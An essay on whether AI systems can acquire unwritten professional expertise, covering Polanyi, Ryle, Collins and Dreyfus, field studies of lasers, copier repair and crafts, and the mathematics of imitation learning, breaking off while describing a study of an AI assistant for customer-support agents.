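# Can AI systems learn tacit professional knowledge that was never written down?

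## What tacit knowledge is and why it was expected to limit automation

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in skilled work but has not put, or cannot fully put, into words. Explicit knowledge is stated in words, rules, diagrams or formulas that another person can use. An anatomy textbook contains explicit knowledge, while a surgeon's feel for how hard to pull on a swollen appendix is mostly tacit. Economists long expected tacit knowledge to prevent the automation of much skilled work.

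In a keyhole (minimally invasive) appendix operation, the surgeon passes long hand-held instruments through small cuts in the abdomen and watches a screen showing video from a camera called an endoscope. The video remains after the operation, but the instruments' movements are lost, including how deep each one went, how it turned and when its jaws closed. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss and a sensor built to prevent it. Surgical robots record the surgeon's movements as a by-product, but in a sample of American hospital admissions from 2012 to 2019, surgeons worked without a robot in about three of every four minimally invasive abdominal operations. Those operations required fine manual skill, yet left almost no data on how the surgeons moved their hands.

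A surgeon might be unable to describe those movements, and nobody measured them either. These two problems have separate remedies, but people who discuss tacit knowledge tend to treat them as one.

### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1945), in *Knowing How and Knowing That*, separated knowledge of facts from the ability to do things. In his example, a clever chess player gives a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorises them all but still plays badly, because he does not see which maxim the position calls for or how to follow it. Another maxim about when to use the others would not help, because he would have to apply that one intelligently too, which would require yet another maxim, and so on without end. Ryle concluded that skill cannot consist of facts that the skilled person consults before acting.

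For decades, philosophers mostly accepted that knowing how is distinct from knowing that. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, the debate has reopened in the last twenty years, and intellectualists now argue that knowing how is a kind of knowing that. On a simple version of their view, to know how to swim is to know, of some way of swimming, that it is a way to swim. One objection imagines a learner whose instructor points at a swimmer and truthfully says that the learner could swim like that. The learner now knows the fact but still can't swim. Many intellectualists reply that the learner has to grasp the fact in a "practical" form, which critics find obscure. The dispute matters less for machines than one might expect, because both sides have to allow that someone can be told a true sentence about a skill and still be unable to perform it.

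Ryle held, however, that it is "always possible in principle, if not in practice" to explain why a skilled person tends to succeed. Even when an expert acts well without reciting any principle, someone may be able to work out the principle afterwards.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, stated the better-known thesis in *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell." He had set out the reasoning earlier in *Tacit Knowing* (1962), where he observed that a cyclist may have no idea how she keeps her balance, or an entirely wrong idea, and still cycle perfectly well. Polanyi argued that in any skill, people rely on many particulars while attending to something else, and that their performance fails when they turn their attention to the particulars. A batsman, for example, watches the ball and relies on his sense of the bat; if he looks at the bat, he misses the stroke.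 Polanyi thought recognition worked the same way. Lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have learnt at the bedside what a disease looks like.

Polanyi's claim is about what people can tell us of their own knowledge, which is narrower than it is often taken to be. It leaves mostly open how much an outside observer could find out with good enough instruments. He knew that motion studies could identify some of the muscular acts in a skill. He saw no contradiction, because before the study the performer could already do those things but could not say what they were. He added that such studies are always incomplete, since a learner must still discover the knack of combining the acts.

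### Why knowledge stays tacit

The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, divided tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps it from becoming explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could describe if somebody made the effort. Collins writes in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to reviewers of the book, that it stays tacit "for no deep reason". Someone is keeping a secret, or an expert does not realise what the other person needs to hear. Collins's workplace example is scientists learning to build a new type of laser, the TEA-laser, in the early 1970s. They needed contact with people who had already built one, and much of what they learned from them was ordinary information that nobody had thought or wished to pass on.

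Somatic tacit knowledge is skill held in the body, such as balancing on a bicycle. A professional example is medical percussion, which Polanyi discusses. A doctor taps the patient's body and judges what lies beneath from the sound and the feel together.

Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community, and a person acquires it by taking part in the community's life. Collins grants that a machine can do much of a master baker's work, but he argues that judging how imperfect a loaf can be and still be acceptable depends on a standard that people share and keep adjusting. He argues that relational and somatic knowledge can in principle be made explicit, but that collective knowledge cannot "as far as we can foresee". He bases an argument about what machines lack on this claim, though he does not rule out making collective knowledge explicit, since a scientific explanation of social life might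 be found tomorrow.

Most jobs mix all three kinds, and Collins observes that they feel the same to a newcomer. Whether the newcomer lacks a trade secret, a movement of the wrist or a shared standard, they have to spend time with people who have it. A long apprenticeship is therefore weak evidence that the knowledge in a job cannot be stated, because the apprentice may spend some of those years learning things the master could have explained in an afternoon if anyone had known to ask.

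### Unwritten, unsayable and unrecorded

We call knowledge unwritten if nobody has written it down, and unsayable if the expert cannot state it even under patient questioning. We call it unrecorded if it isn't captured in any data, whether text, video, logs of decisions or traces of movement.

An experiment that Polanyi cites shows that a skill can be fully recorded even when the person who has it cannot describe it. The psychologist Ralph Hefferline and his collaborators found that people could learn to silence an unpleasant noise with a muscular twitch too slight for them to feel. Interviews would not have revealed the twitch, but the experimenters could observe it by amplifying the muscle's electrical currents a million times.

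Records also differ in what information they contain. Polanyi tells how Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, hesitated to identify a suspected accomplice named Gold from photographs. Fuchs recognised Gold only when he saw a film of him walking. The photographs did not show Gold's gait. Similarly, endoscope video does not record the exact position of an instrument. Software can estimate the position from the picture, but with errors of several millimetres.

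The remedy depends on why the knowledge is missing from the written record. If it is only unwritten, an employer can pay someone to write it down. If it cannot be put into words, a person has to watch the expert, or a machine has to learn from the expert's actions. If it was never recorded in any form, a better learning method will help only if the missing part can be recovered from existing records. Otherwise, someone first has to collect the data by fitting a sensor, saving the file or asking experts to repeat the work under observation.

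### Polanyi's paradox

Economists drew on Polanyi to work out which work computers would take over. In 2003 David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane modeled a job as a bundle of tasks. Some tasks, such as bookkeeping calculations and repetitive assembly, are routine, meaning that a machine can do them by following explicit rules. Others, such as persuading a client or driving a truck through traffic, are non-routine, because nobody knows the rules well enough to program them. The economists took this second category from Polanyi and quoted his remark that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar can replace the skill of a driver.

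Tacit knowledge was expected to limit automation because a programmer must specify each step of a task, and for a great many skills nobody can state the steps. Those skills would therefore stay with people. In 2014 Autor named this limit Polanyi's paradox and described two ways around it. Engineers can simplify the environment until the task no longer requires the skill, as when a warehouse gives its robots a marked floor and keeps people off it. Or they can use machine learning, in which a program infers a pattern from many examples without a programmer writing out the rules.

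Simplifying the environment makes a human skill unnecessary in one place, but the skill remains tacit. Machine learning challenges the argument itself, because it does not require anybody to state the steps, but it does require examples. Programs learnt to recognise faces, a skill that people have never been able to explain, once there were large collections of labelled pictures to learn from. For tasks like this, the limit is now what people have recorded rather than what experts can explain.

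### The knowledge acquisition bottleneck

Computer scientists had met the same difficulty decades before Autor named it. In the 1970s and 1980s, many of them built expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge to a narrow class of problems, usually as a long list of if-then rules drawn from interviews. Edward Feigenbaum (1977), in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*, called the work knowledge engineering and described experts much as Polanyi had, writing that the expert "knows more than he is aware of knowing." Feigenbaum was more hopeful about recovering this private knowledge. He reported that a second person could uncover it by painstaking analysis, provided that the expert worked through many specific cases and did not speak only in general terms.

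His opening example was PUFF, a program that diagnosed lung disease from breathing tests at the Pacific Medical Center in San Francisco. Its diagnostic knowledge consisted of 55 rules that no medical textbook contained. Engineers drew the rules out of one specialist using 100 chosen cases, which took under 50 hours of the specialist's time. They wrote down each rule as it emerged, added it to the program and ran more cases. The specialist was sometimes surprised and sometimes frustrated when the rules so far led logically to wrong diagnoses. On 150 new cases, the program's diagnoses matched an expert's roughly 90 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the disease and on whether a diagnosis one degree of severity off counted as a match.

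PUFF is good evidence that unwritten knowledge can be put into words, but it is a favourable case. Its rules worked from a machine's measurements of the patient's breath, so nobody had to describe what a doctor hears and feels when tapping a chest. The test also measured agreement with an expert rather than patient outcomes.

Elsewhere the interviews went more slowly. An engineer had to draw out each rule, test it on cases, fix whatever it broke, and start again when practice changed. People in the field called this the knowledge acquisition bottleneck. A 1986 workshop on the problem, planned for about 40 specialists, drew some 120 papers. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) contrasted what they considered unrealistic expectations of such programs with the results of actual projects, and offered guidelines for choosing applications that might succeed.

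### How a machine could acquire expertise now

Current AI systems learn most of what they can do from data, and they do so in several ways. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on examples of a particular task. For instance, a developer might take a model that already writes fluent English and train it on several thousand good insurance assessments. Imitation learning trains a system to reproduce the actions an expert took in recorded situations. A surgical system, for example, learns to produce the movement that the surgeon made after a given camera picture. In reinforcement learning, the system makes attempts, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Where no simple test of success exists, the score may come from a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. A rubric for a legal memorandum might give points for identifying the governing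 statute and deduct points for citing a judgment that does not exist.

With these methods, machines can acquire expertise through four channels, one of which is existing text. Language models are trained on textbooks, manuals, case reports and practitioners' arguments on internet forums, and they may pick up a practice that many authors took for granted but none spelled out. They cannot learn knowledge through this channel if it left no trace in writing.

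Knowledge can also reach a system through what experts say. Elicitation is any procedure that puts an expert's knowledge into a form that other people or a machine can use, such as the interviews behind PUFF. Cognitive task analysis, a later and more disciplined form of elicitation, combines structured interviews with observation to identify the cues and decisions that experts use without noticing. AI developers now also buy expert annotation, paying professionals to label, rank, correct, grade or write examples for training and testing models. Some annotation requires experts to state what they know, as when a lawyer writes a rubric for a good memorandum, but a lawyer can also use judgement to pick the better of two memoranda without being able to explain the choice.

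Experts leave behavioural records as they work, including decisions, corrections, video and instrument movements. If these records are detailed enough, an AI system can learn from them what experts cannot put into words, without needing any explanation. However, the system has seen only the cases in the records. If the cases it meets in use are different, which researchers call distribution shift, the behaviour it copied may go wrong.

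The remaining channel is feedback on outcomes, such as whether the patient recovered, the weld held or the investment paid off. A machine that learns from outcomes does not need the expert to speak or even be present. It may arrive at a method that no expert uses, in which case it has gained the ability without the expert's knowledge. This works extremely well where the result is quick and clear, as in chess. But an investor may wait ten years to learn whether a decision was sound, and even then cannot easily separate judgement from luck.

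## The case that unwritten expertise resists machines

Those who think unwritten expertise resists machines argue that some knowledge stops working, or is lost, when anyone tries to state it. This is a stronger claim than that experts are often bad at explaining themselves, because it implies that better interviews would not help. Polanyi and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus based their arguments on how skilled people attend and act. Harry Collins and several anthropologists followed people who were trying to learn a craft or copy a device, and noted where they got stuck.

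### Looking past the clues

In Polanyi's terms, a batsman watching the ball has focal awareness of it and only subsidiary awareness of his bat. Lowney (2026), in *The Rise of the Machine*, explains the difference with a portrait of the American campaigner Ida B. Wells that an artist made from pamphlets and photographs of women. From a distance, viewers see the photographs as parts of Wells's face, but if they focus on one photograph, they see somebody else and no longer see Wells.

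Polanyi concluded that nobody can fully specify the clues behind a skill. A pianist can attend to her fingers and report what they do in a hard passage, but her report describes how they move while she is attending to them. She also relies on further clues to observe her fingers, and if she turns her attention to those, she will rely on still others, so her account can keep growing without ever being complete.

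Polanyi also gave a formula for riding a bicycle. A rider who tips to one side by an angle α must steer into a curve on that side whose radius is proportional to v²/α, where v is her speed. Cyclists roughly follow this rule without knowing it, and learning it doesn't help anyone ride. But *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Collins's observation that a robot with much faster reactions might ride by the formula. So even if Polanyi is right that the rule is useless to cyclists, it doesn't follow that a machine cannot cycle.

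Lowney goes further and argues that neural networks, the kind of program behind current AI, have much the same structure as Polanyi's tacit knowing. Their intermediate layers combine inputs that mean little on their own into an output, and programmers can't readily say what the units in those layers are doing. The comparison is loose, since engineers can read every number in a network, but nobody can inspect a pianist's skill in that detail. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, similarly argues that language models can acquire tacit knowledge as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990. If either is right, Polanyi's argument counts against programming a skill as a list of rules but not against learning it from examples.

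### Experts without rules

Dreyfus attacked the assumption that expertise consists of rules the expert has forgotten she is using. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, granted that beginners follow rules. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor gave her. With practice she goes by the sound of the engine, and eventually she changes gear without deciding to. According to the brothers, she has by then stopped using the rules and responds to each situation as she has responded to thousands like it. If an engineer asks her for rules, she will give the ones she learned as a beginner, and a program that follows them will drive worse than she does.

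As evidence, the brothers had Julio Kaplan, an International Master, play chess at five seconds a move while adding up numbers read to him about once a second. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master. The addition must have left him little attention for working through moves, although the result does not rule out unconscious calculation. The brothers also cited research on air force instructors who taught trainee pilots to scan their instruments in a fixed order. Eye-tracking showed that the instructors did not follow this order themselves. Interviewing them would have produced the wrong rule, but the eye-tracker recorded what they actually did, which weakens the inference that their skill lies beyond the reach of data.

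Dreyfus became notorious for predicting that no computer would beat a grandmaster at chess. Collins (2024), in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, defends him as "not as wrong as it appears", arguing that the number of possible continuations explodes with each move and that nearly everyone was surprised when a computer won by searching only a little further ahead than earlier machines had. This defense seems generous, because although Dreyfus may have been right about how grandmasters see the board, he assumed that a machine would have to see it the same way. According to ACM Ubiquity's *Why We Don’t Know Know-How*, he also denied that machines could reach expertise by adjusting themselves through feedback, because expert skill depends so deeply on having a body. Chess programs have since done so by playing millions of games against themselves. The part of his argument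 that remains concerns work in the open world, where there are no fixed rules and practice is slow and expensive.

### Copying a laser from the journals

*The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) reports fieldwork that does not depend on any theory of the expert mind. In the summer of 1971, eighteen months after a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, seven British laboratories had built one or were trying to. Collins interviewed scientists at all seven, and later at the five North American laboratories that had passed the technique to Britain. The laser suited his purpose because anyone could tell whether a laboratory had learned to build one by checking whether it worked.

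Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with one that already had a working laser. Scientists told him of two attempts to learn from somebody who had all the details but had never built a laser himself, and both failed. Another British group built what they thought was an exact copy of a working laser, but could not make it work and gave up.

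Some of this was secrecy. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory said that a published article contains "always enough to show that you've done it" but never enough for anyone else to do it. Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing. Collins also noted an apparent etiquette that let visitors remember what they saw but not photograph it.

Even people who wanted to help did not always know what mattered. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser's electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously could not overcome the difficulties. Another laboratory built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group built one with lengths of aluminium banister rail.

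Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, return to a subtler case, involving a laser with a capacitor about the size of a car battery. Someone working from the circuit diagram would naturally stand the capacitor on the bench, leaving the wire to the laser's top electrode too long. A long wire has a high inductance, meaning that it opposes rapid changes in current, and the laser would fail. Scientists who had seen a working model tended to mount the capacitor as its builders had, upside down in a frame just above the electrode. This kept the wire short, although they didn't know that it had to be.

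*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that if nobody knew the wire had to be short, there was no knowledge to pass on, only a feature that was preserved when people copied the layout. The objection is fair, and it helps the case for machines. A learner who can succeed by copying a layout that nobody understands needs an accurate picture of it, and a camera could have supplied that if etiquette had allowed one.

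By the time Collins published, another team had written an unusually full article with scale drawings, photographs and part numbers. An American laboratory was trying to build a laser from it, but had first telephoned that team to check the tolerances. Collins did not yet know whether the attempt would succeed. He also warned that his example probably favoured his thesis more than most would, because the field was so new that scientists had learned little of the necessary craft in their training.

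His later study concerned the quality factor of sapphire, which is higher the more slowly a vibration in the material dies away. Russian physicists had measured it about twenty years before Western laboratories repeated the measurement in the summer of 1999. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge. An editorial in Nature gives an example. The thread that held the sapphire needed grease, and a translated Russian paper mentioned a fatty film but not its source. Western researchers struggled with various lubricants for years before they realised that one of the Russians sometimes ran the thread across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The editorial calls this know-how that only direct contact can pass on. Yet the editorial itself explains it in a sentence, and a film of the Russian at work would have shown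 it to anyone who thought to watch his hands.

### Copier repairers and craft apprentices

Julian Orr, an anthropologist and former technician, followed Xerox's photocopier repairers on their rounds in the 1980s and published *Talking about Machines* in 1996. Xerox's manuals led the repairers from an error code through a series of tests to the part they should replace. In the best-known episode, a technician and a more senior specialist faced a copier whose error codes did not match its symptoms, and the manual did not cover the discrepancy. They kept running the machine and told each other stories about earlier copiers with similar symptoms, until they thought of a fault that would explain everything they had seen. It was a short circuit in a part that the code did not indicate. Technicians then told one another this story so that the next person to see the code would distrust it.

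A system trained only on Xerox's manuals would have learned the misleading path and none of the technicians' stories. But Orr tape-recorded many of them and printed transcripts. Xerox later built a database called Eureka, in which technicians wrote down repair tips for colleagues to check and use. Much of the technicians' lore had therefore gone unwritten because they had nowhere to record it.

Crafts are harder to write down. The anthropologist Trevor Marchand worked as a labourer for a family of minaret builders in Sana'a, Yemen, in the 1990s. The builders used no drawings and explained little. Apprentices watched and copied, and masters corrected their mistakes. Marchand argued that apprentices learned how a master builder conducts himself together with how he lays brick. He later trained as a woodworker at a London college, where teachers explained much more and students used drawings.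 He found that students there still learned much of the posture and pressure of a stroke by watching a tutor make it.

The sociologist Erin O'Connor took glassblowing classes in New York and in 2005 published an account of trying to gather molten glass on the end of a pipe. At first she focused on the separate instructions about the pipe and worked clumsily. Later she focused on the glass and felt the pipe only as a means of reaching it. She described this change in Polanyi's terms, and her account is good evidence that his description fits real learning. It also points to a limit on ordinary recordings, since a glassblower relies partly on weight and heat, which video does not capture.

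An observer can see other features of a craft that the craftspeople have never written down. Jean Lave, who studied tailors' apprentices in Liberia in the 1970s, found that they learned the steps of making a garment in reverse order. They started with buttons and hems on nearly finished clothes, then learned to sew the pieces together, and last learned to cut the cloth, where a mistake is expensive. No tailor had drawn up this curriculum, but Lave could describe it after watching enough apprentices.

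All these researchers studied learning by joining in, which is a good way to notice what manuals omit. None of them compared apprentices with learners who had a richer record of the work than a manual, such as film from several angles or force measurements, so their findings don't show whether such learners would have failed.

### The bread machine

The management scholar Ikujiro Nonaka told a story that seems to show a craft passing into a machine. In 1985, engineers at Matsushita, the Japanese electronics company, were developing a home bread-maker that overcooked the crust and left the middle raw. They compared X-rays of dough kneaded by the machine and by professional bakers, but this did not solve the problem. Ikuko Tanaka, a software developer, then apprenticed herself to the head baker of a well-regarded Osaka hotel and noticed that he twisted the dough as he stretched it. After about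 a year of trial and error with the engineers, she reproduced the movement by adding special ribs inside the machine, and the product sold extremely well. In Nonaka's theory, Tanaka acquired the baker's tacit knowledge by working beside him and then made it explicit, so that the company could build it into the machine.

In *Conceptualizing knowledge creation*, Gourlay doubts Nonaka's evidence that engineers captured a baker's tacit knowledge in a bread-making machine. Nonaka's accounts differ on whether the problem was the taste of the bread or the kneading, and Gourlay says that taste depends on the ingredients, the maturing of the dough and the baking, but not on kneading. The engineers changed many other things during a long development, so they may have credited the wrong change. Gourlay also thinks that instead of extracting the baker's knowledge, they designed a new way of making bread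 that a machine could carry out, much as engineers achieved flight only after they gave up copying birds.

Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested Nonaka's claim by making bread by hand and then with a bread-maker, and comparing the actions involved. They distinguished actions like saluting, which can be reproduced by repeating the same movement, from actions like greeting, which must vary with the company and the occasion because the same words in the wrong setting may come across as a joke or an insult. They found that the machine mimics only the mechanical side of a few of the baker's salute-like actions. They call it a "social prosthesis" because the people around it make up for what the machine and its manual lack.

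This is a good reply to Nonaka but a weaker one to anyone worried about bakers' jobs, because the household still gets its loaf without a baker. Collins and Ribeiro concede this when they describe the machine as fitting into a "rearranged world", the same workaround Autor described for robots in a marked-out warehouse. If users, manuals and packaged ingredients can together replace a master baker, he can lose his job even though the machine never acquired his knowledge.

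### What only members know

Collins accepts that machines can in principle do anything the body does, but he sees collective knowledge as the barrier. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* discusses his reply to Dreyfus's point that skilled typists slow down if they think about the rules they first learned. Collins attributes this to human nerves and muscles, and argues that a machine could follow the rules explicitly and type as fast as any person.

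Collins argued that riding a bicycle in traffic depends on unspoken conventions that differ from place to place. In a passage that the blog Knowledge Problem (2010) reproduces, he called these conventions "unknowable to any entity but humans". Lowney notes that both Dreyfus and Collins said computers would never drive in traffic, and that cars now do. Collins could answer, as he did about bread, that other drivers and the companies' remote staff make up for what the car doesn't understand. That answer would preserve his theory of knowledge but abandon its prediction about what machines can do, and that prediction was what made the theory interesting to economists.

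Large language models challenge Collins's view more strongly because they learn from a community's language. Collins (2024) welcomes them as being much closer to human socialisation than the rule-based programs he used to criticise, but he thinks they start in the wrong place. A child first learns to speak, and to tell true from false, in a family that describes the world consistently. School adds written language, and an apprenticeship or a degree adds a specialism. A language model starts part-way through schooling and learns only from what is online, where only statistical differences distinguish cranks from experts. Collins imagines that a newborn who could miraculously read, but had only the internet to learn from, would not form a stable picture of the world either. He therefore does not blame the problem on the machine's lack of consciousness.

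Collins and Thorne argue that scientists learn which papers to take seriously through talk in small, closed groups, and that language models lack this professional judgement partly because "they are not invited into the forums" where the talk happens. Collins had once sent some gravitational-wave physicists a paper by a physics professor that attacked the standard design of their detectors. It looked professional, but they declined to pursue it because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the citations were incestuous, and something about the style was off. Several of these reasons, however, rest on written evidence that a program can check, such as the author's record and the number of self-citations. Collins and Thorne answer that nobody can say how much self-citation is too much, and that their own paper, which cites Collins heavily, might fail the test.

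Collins and Thorne also ran an experiment in April 2025, based on the Monty Hall puzzle. In the original puzzle, a contestant picks one of three boxes, hoping for the car and not one of two goats. The host then opens another box to reveal a goat, and the contestant is more likely to win the car by switching to the remaining box. They set the game after an apocalypse and asked 20 language models whether the contestant should switch. All 20 said yes. Fourteen people replied to the same question, but Collins and Thorne set aside four answers, two for giving no reasons and two for disputing the original puzzle. The other ten people all considered that a survivor might prefer the goat.

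The comparison was slightly uneven because the researchers first explained the ordinary puzzle and its solution to the people, but gave the models only the question. The explanation may have made the apocalypse stand out to the people. The models are also well out of date. Collins and Thorne expected later models to pass, and said in advance that this would show only that people had written about the puzzle or that developers had patched the answer in. By that standard, no success with a published puzzle could count against their view. A fairer test would use a new puzzle each time, one that had not been published before the models were trained.

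Most importantly, they concede that models can now handle spoken language, or soon will, and that a model might learn from experts' conversation much as Collins did in 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists. They add that it would still lack the general physics training that comes before the specialism, but Collins lacked it too. They also worry that large amounts of uncontrolled talk would be dangerous, because scientists are careful about whom they listen to. These concerns are reasons to choose the recordings carefully, but they do not make the knowledge impossible to learn.

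### The argument premise by premise

Drawn from all these authors, the strongest version runs as follows.

1. Skilled workers rely on knowledge that they have not stated and often cannot state. (Empirical.)
2. People who have only the written account of a skill usually fail at it. (Empirical.)
3. They succeed once they spend time with practitioners, and nothing else would supply what the text lacks. (Empirical, but the field studies tested only the first half.)
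4. Part of what they learn is a shared standard that keeps changing, and only members of the community can keep up with it. (The change is empirical; the restriction to members comes from Collins's theory of knowledge.)
5. Machines learn from records and are not members of any community. (Empirical, and open to change.)
6. Therefore machines cannot acquire this part of expertise. (Conclusion.)

The fieldwork supports the first two premises well, though with small numbers, but it gives less support to the third. Collins compared written sources with personal contact, and personal contact worked better every time. But a visitor to a laboratory not only joins the group but also sees the apparatus, hears the talk and can try things out in front of someone who knows. The study cannot separate these effects. Where researchers later identified the missing piece, it was often something that a modest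 record would have held: a photograph of the capacitor, a film of the greasy thread, a tape of two repairers talking. The studies therefore establish that text alone is not enough for many skills. To show that no record would be enough, researchers would have had to give learners a rich record and find that they still failed. For a skill like O'Connor's, that record would have to include force and temperature, and robots that copy manual skill depend on sensors for this reason.

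Collins's fourth premise is stronger because it holds even if everything is recorded perfectly. Film of every loaf a baker approved last year does not show what customers will accept next year. But the baker can't know that in advance either. She keeps up by seeing what sells and hearing complaints, and a machine could receive the same information if someone kept sending it. Collins would say that the information makes sense only to someone with the right upbringing in that society. He and Thorne suggest that researchers could now study this directly by exposing models to speech in the structured way a growing person meets it, in experiments that would be unethical to perform on a child.

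## The case that machines can learn it by watching what experts do

A surgeon who can feel when to stop cutting will sometimes stop where a surgeon without that sense would go on. Knowledge that affects what experts do therefore leaves a pattern in their actions, and a machine with enough recorded cases may find the pattern without anyone explaining it. Eye-tracking captured such a pattern in the flight instructors the Dreyfus brothers described.

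AI developers have largely moved from asking experts how they work to having machines learn from what experts do. *The Economics of Generative AI* (Brynjolfsson and Li, 2024) describes how the field turned to learning from examples after expert systems had only limited commercial success.

### Copying actions from situations

In its simplest form, which researchers call behaviour cloning, imitation learning needs only a list of pairs. Each pair holds a situation s, as the record describes it, and the action a that the expert took. The learner is a policy, written π, which gives every possible action a probability in every situation. Training adjusts the policy to make this sum as large as possible:

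log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(aₙ | sₙ)

Here π(a₁ | s₁) is the probability the policy gives to the expert's first recorded action in the first recorded situation. The sum rises as the policy gives more probability to what the expert did. The formula has no term for the expert's reasons. A language model learns from text in the same way, with the words so far as the situation and the next word as the action.

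To copy the expert well, a policy needs a record that contains the cues the expert used. The record also has to cover varied cases, because a policy trained only on routine appendix operations has little information about what to do when an appendix has burst. The expert's actions have to be good too, since the formula rewards copying a bad habit as much as a good one.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) proved a version of the condition about cues in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*. If the learner sees everything that the expert's decision depended on, then a policy that matches the expert's choices will also match the expert's results, even if the expert couldn't name any of those cues.

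### When the record leaves out a cue

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 moments in an operation look identical on video. In 70 of them the tissue feels safe and the surgeon cuts. In the other 30 it feels wrong and she stops. A learner that has only the video cannot tell the two groups apart, so it does best by cutting every time, which matches her decision in 70 per cent of cases. If it instead cuts at random 70 per cent of the time, to copy her proportions, it matches her in only 58 per cent. A million more videos would give it a more certain estimate of how often she cuts, but would not help it match her more often. Adding a force sensor to the instrument might raise the match to 100 per cent with the same learning method.

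Zhang and colleagues give the example of a learner that tries to copy how a driver accelerates on a motorway, using drone footage. The footage shows the speed and position of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front, which the driver also watches. In a simplified version where every quantity is 0 or 1, the driver always scores 1. A learner that perfectly copies the driver's behaviour as seen from the air scores 0.5 on average, no better than a coin toss. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) describes a similar case in which the driver reacts to car horns but the learner has only video.

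A missing cue does not always matter. Zhang and colleagues show that the learner could still match the driver's results without seeing the tail light, if the light influenced the driver but had no bearing on whether accelerating was a good idea. The learner may also find a substitute in the record. Tissue that feels tight may also look slightly paler, and a network might pick up the difference even if the surgeon never has. How well the learner can do therefore depends on everything in the record, and listing the senses the expert uses is not enough to determine it.

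### How small errors grow

Even with every cue recorded, a long task is harder to copy than a single decision. For example, if a learner chooses correctly 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent of one another, its chance of getting through 50 steps without a mistake is 0.99^50, or about 61 per cent. Over 200 steps, it is about 13 per cent.

This is too pessimistic because many mistakes do no harm, but it is also too optimistic because real errors are not independent. A learner that drifts towards the edge of the road sees a view that may be missing from the expert's recordings, since the expert never drifted there. It is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes it even further from the situations in the recordings.

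*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that a learner's expected mistakes can grow with the square of the task's length. Let ε be the learner's chance of error in the situations that the expert meets, and T the number of steps. The learner has T chances to make its first mistake, each with a probability of about ε, and that mistake may lead to errors in up to T steps. The expected number of mistakes can therefore be as high as T²ε. With a 1 per cent error rate and 50 steps, that is 25 mistakes, compared with an average of half a mistake if errors were independent. This is a worst case, but some tasks do show quadratic growth.

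Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy attempt the task, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to the earlier recordings, train again on everything, and repeat.

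The learner now gets examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. Ross and colleagues proved that the extra loss can fall to roughly uTε, where ε now measures errors in the situations the learner itself reaches. Here u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can put things right within a few steps, u is small and the extra loss grows only in proportion to the length of the task, T. But u may be as large as T if a mistake cannot be undone, and the guarantee is then no better than before.

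DAgger works much like the corrections that Marchand's minaret builders gave their apprentices. Experts show what they would do without having to explain why, so it suits knowledge that they can't put into words. But it takes a lot of their time, and sharing control with the machine can be awkward. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes how constant switching between the machine's actions and the expert's makes the system oscillate, which makes it hard for the expert to correct. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches, takes over when the machine gets into trouble, and hands control back once it is safe. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, adds that corrections help only if they are accurate and cover the failures that matter.

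Some kinds of action are also harder to copy than others. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary smoothly, as the force and angle of a hand do, copying errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that look well behaved. The errors grow much more slowly when the learner chooses from a fixed set of options, such as possible next words. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), changing the learning procedure cannot remove the exponential growth unless developers also change how they collect the data or how the system carries out its actions. All else being equal, a claims assessor's decisions should therefore be easier to copy than a surgical robot's movements.

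### What the best support agents typed

The best-known workplace evidence comes from a study of customer support, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024). It covered 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American company that sells business software. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines, their customers were small American businesses, and a chat took about 40 minutes.

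Mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, the company gave 1,636 of its agents an AI assistant built on GPT-3, an early large language model. The assistant's developer had fine-tuned the model on past chats labelled with outcomes, such as whether the agent solved the problem and how long it took, and had given extra weight to chats by top performers. The assistant suggested replies and linked to the company's technical documents. Agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

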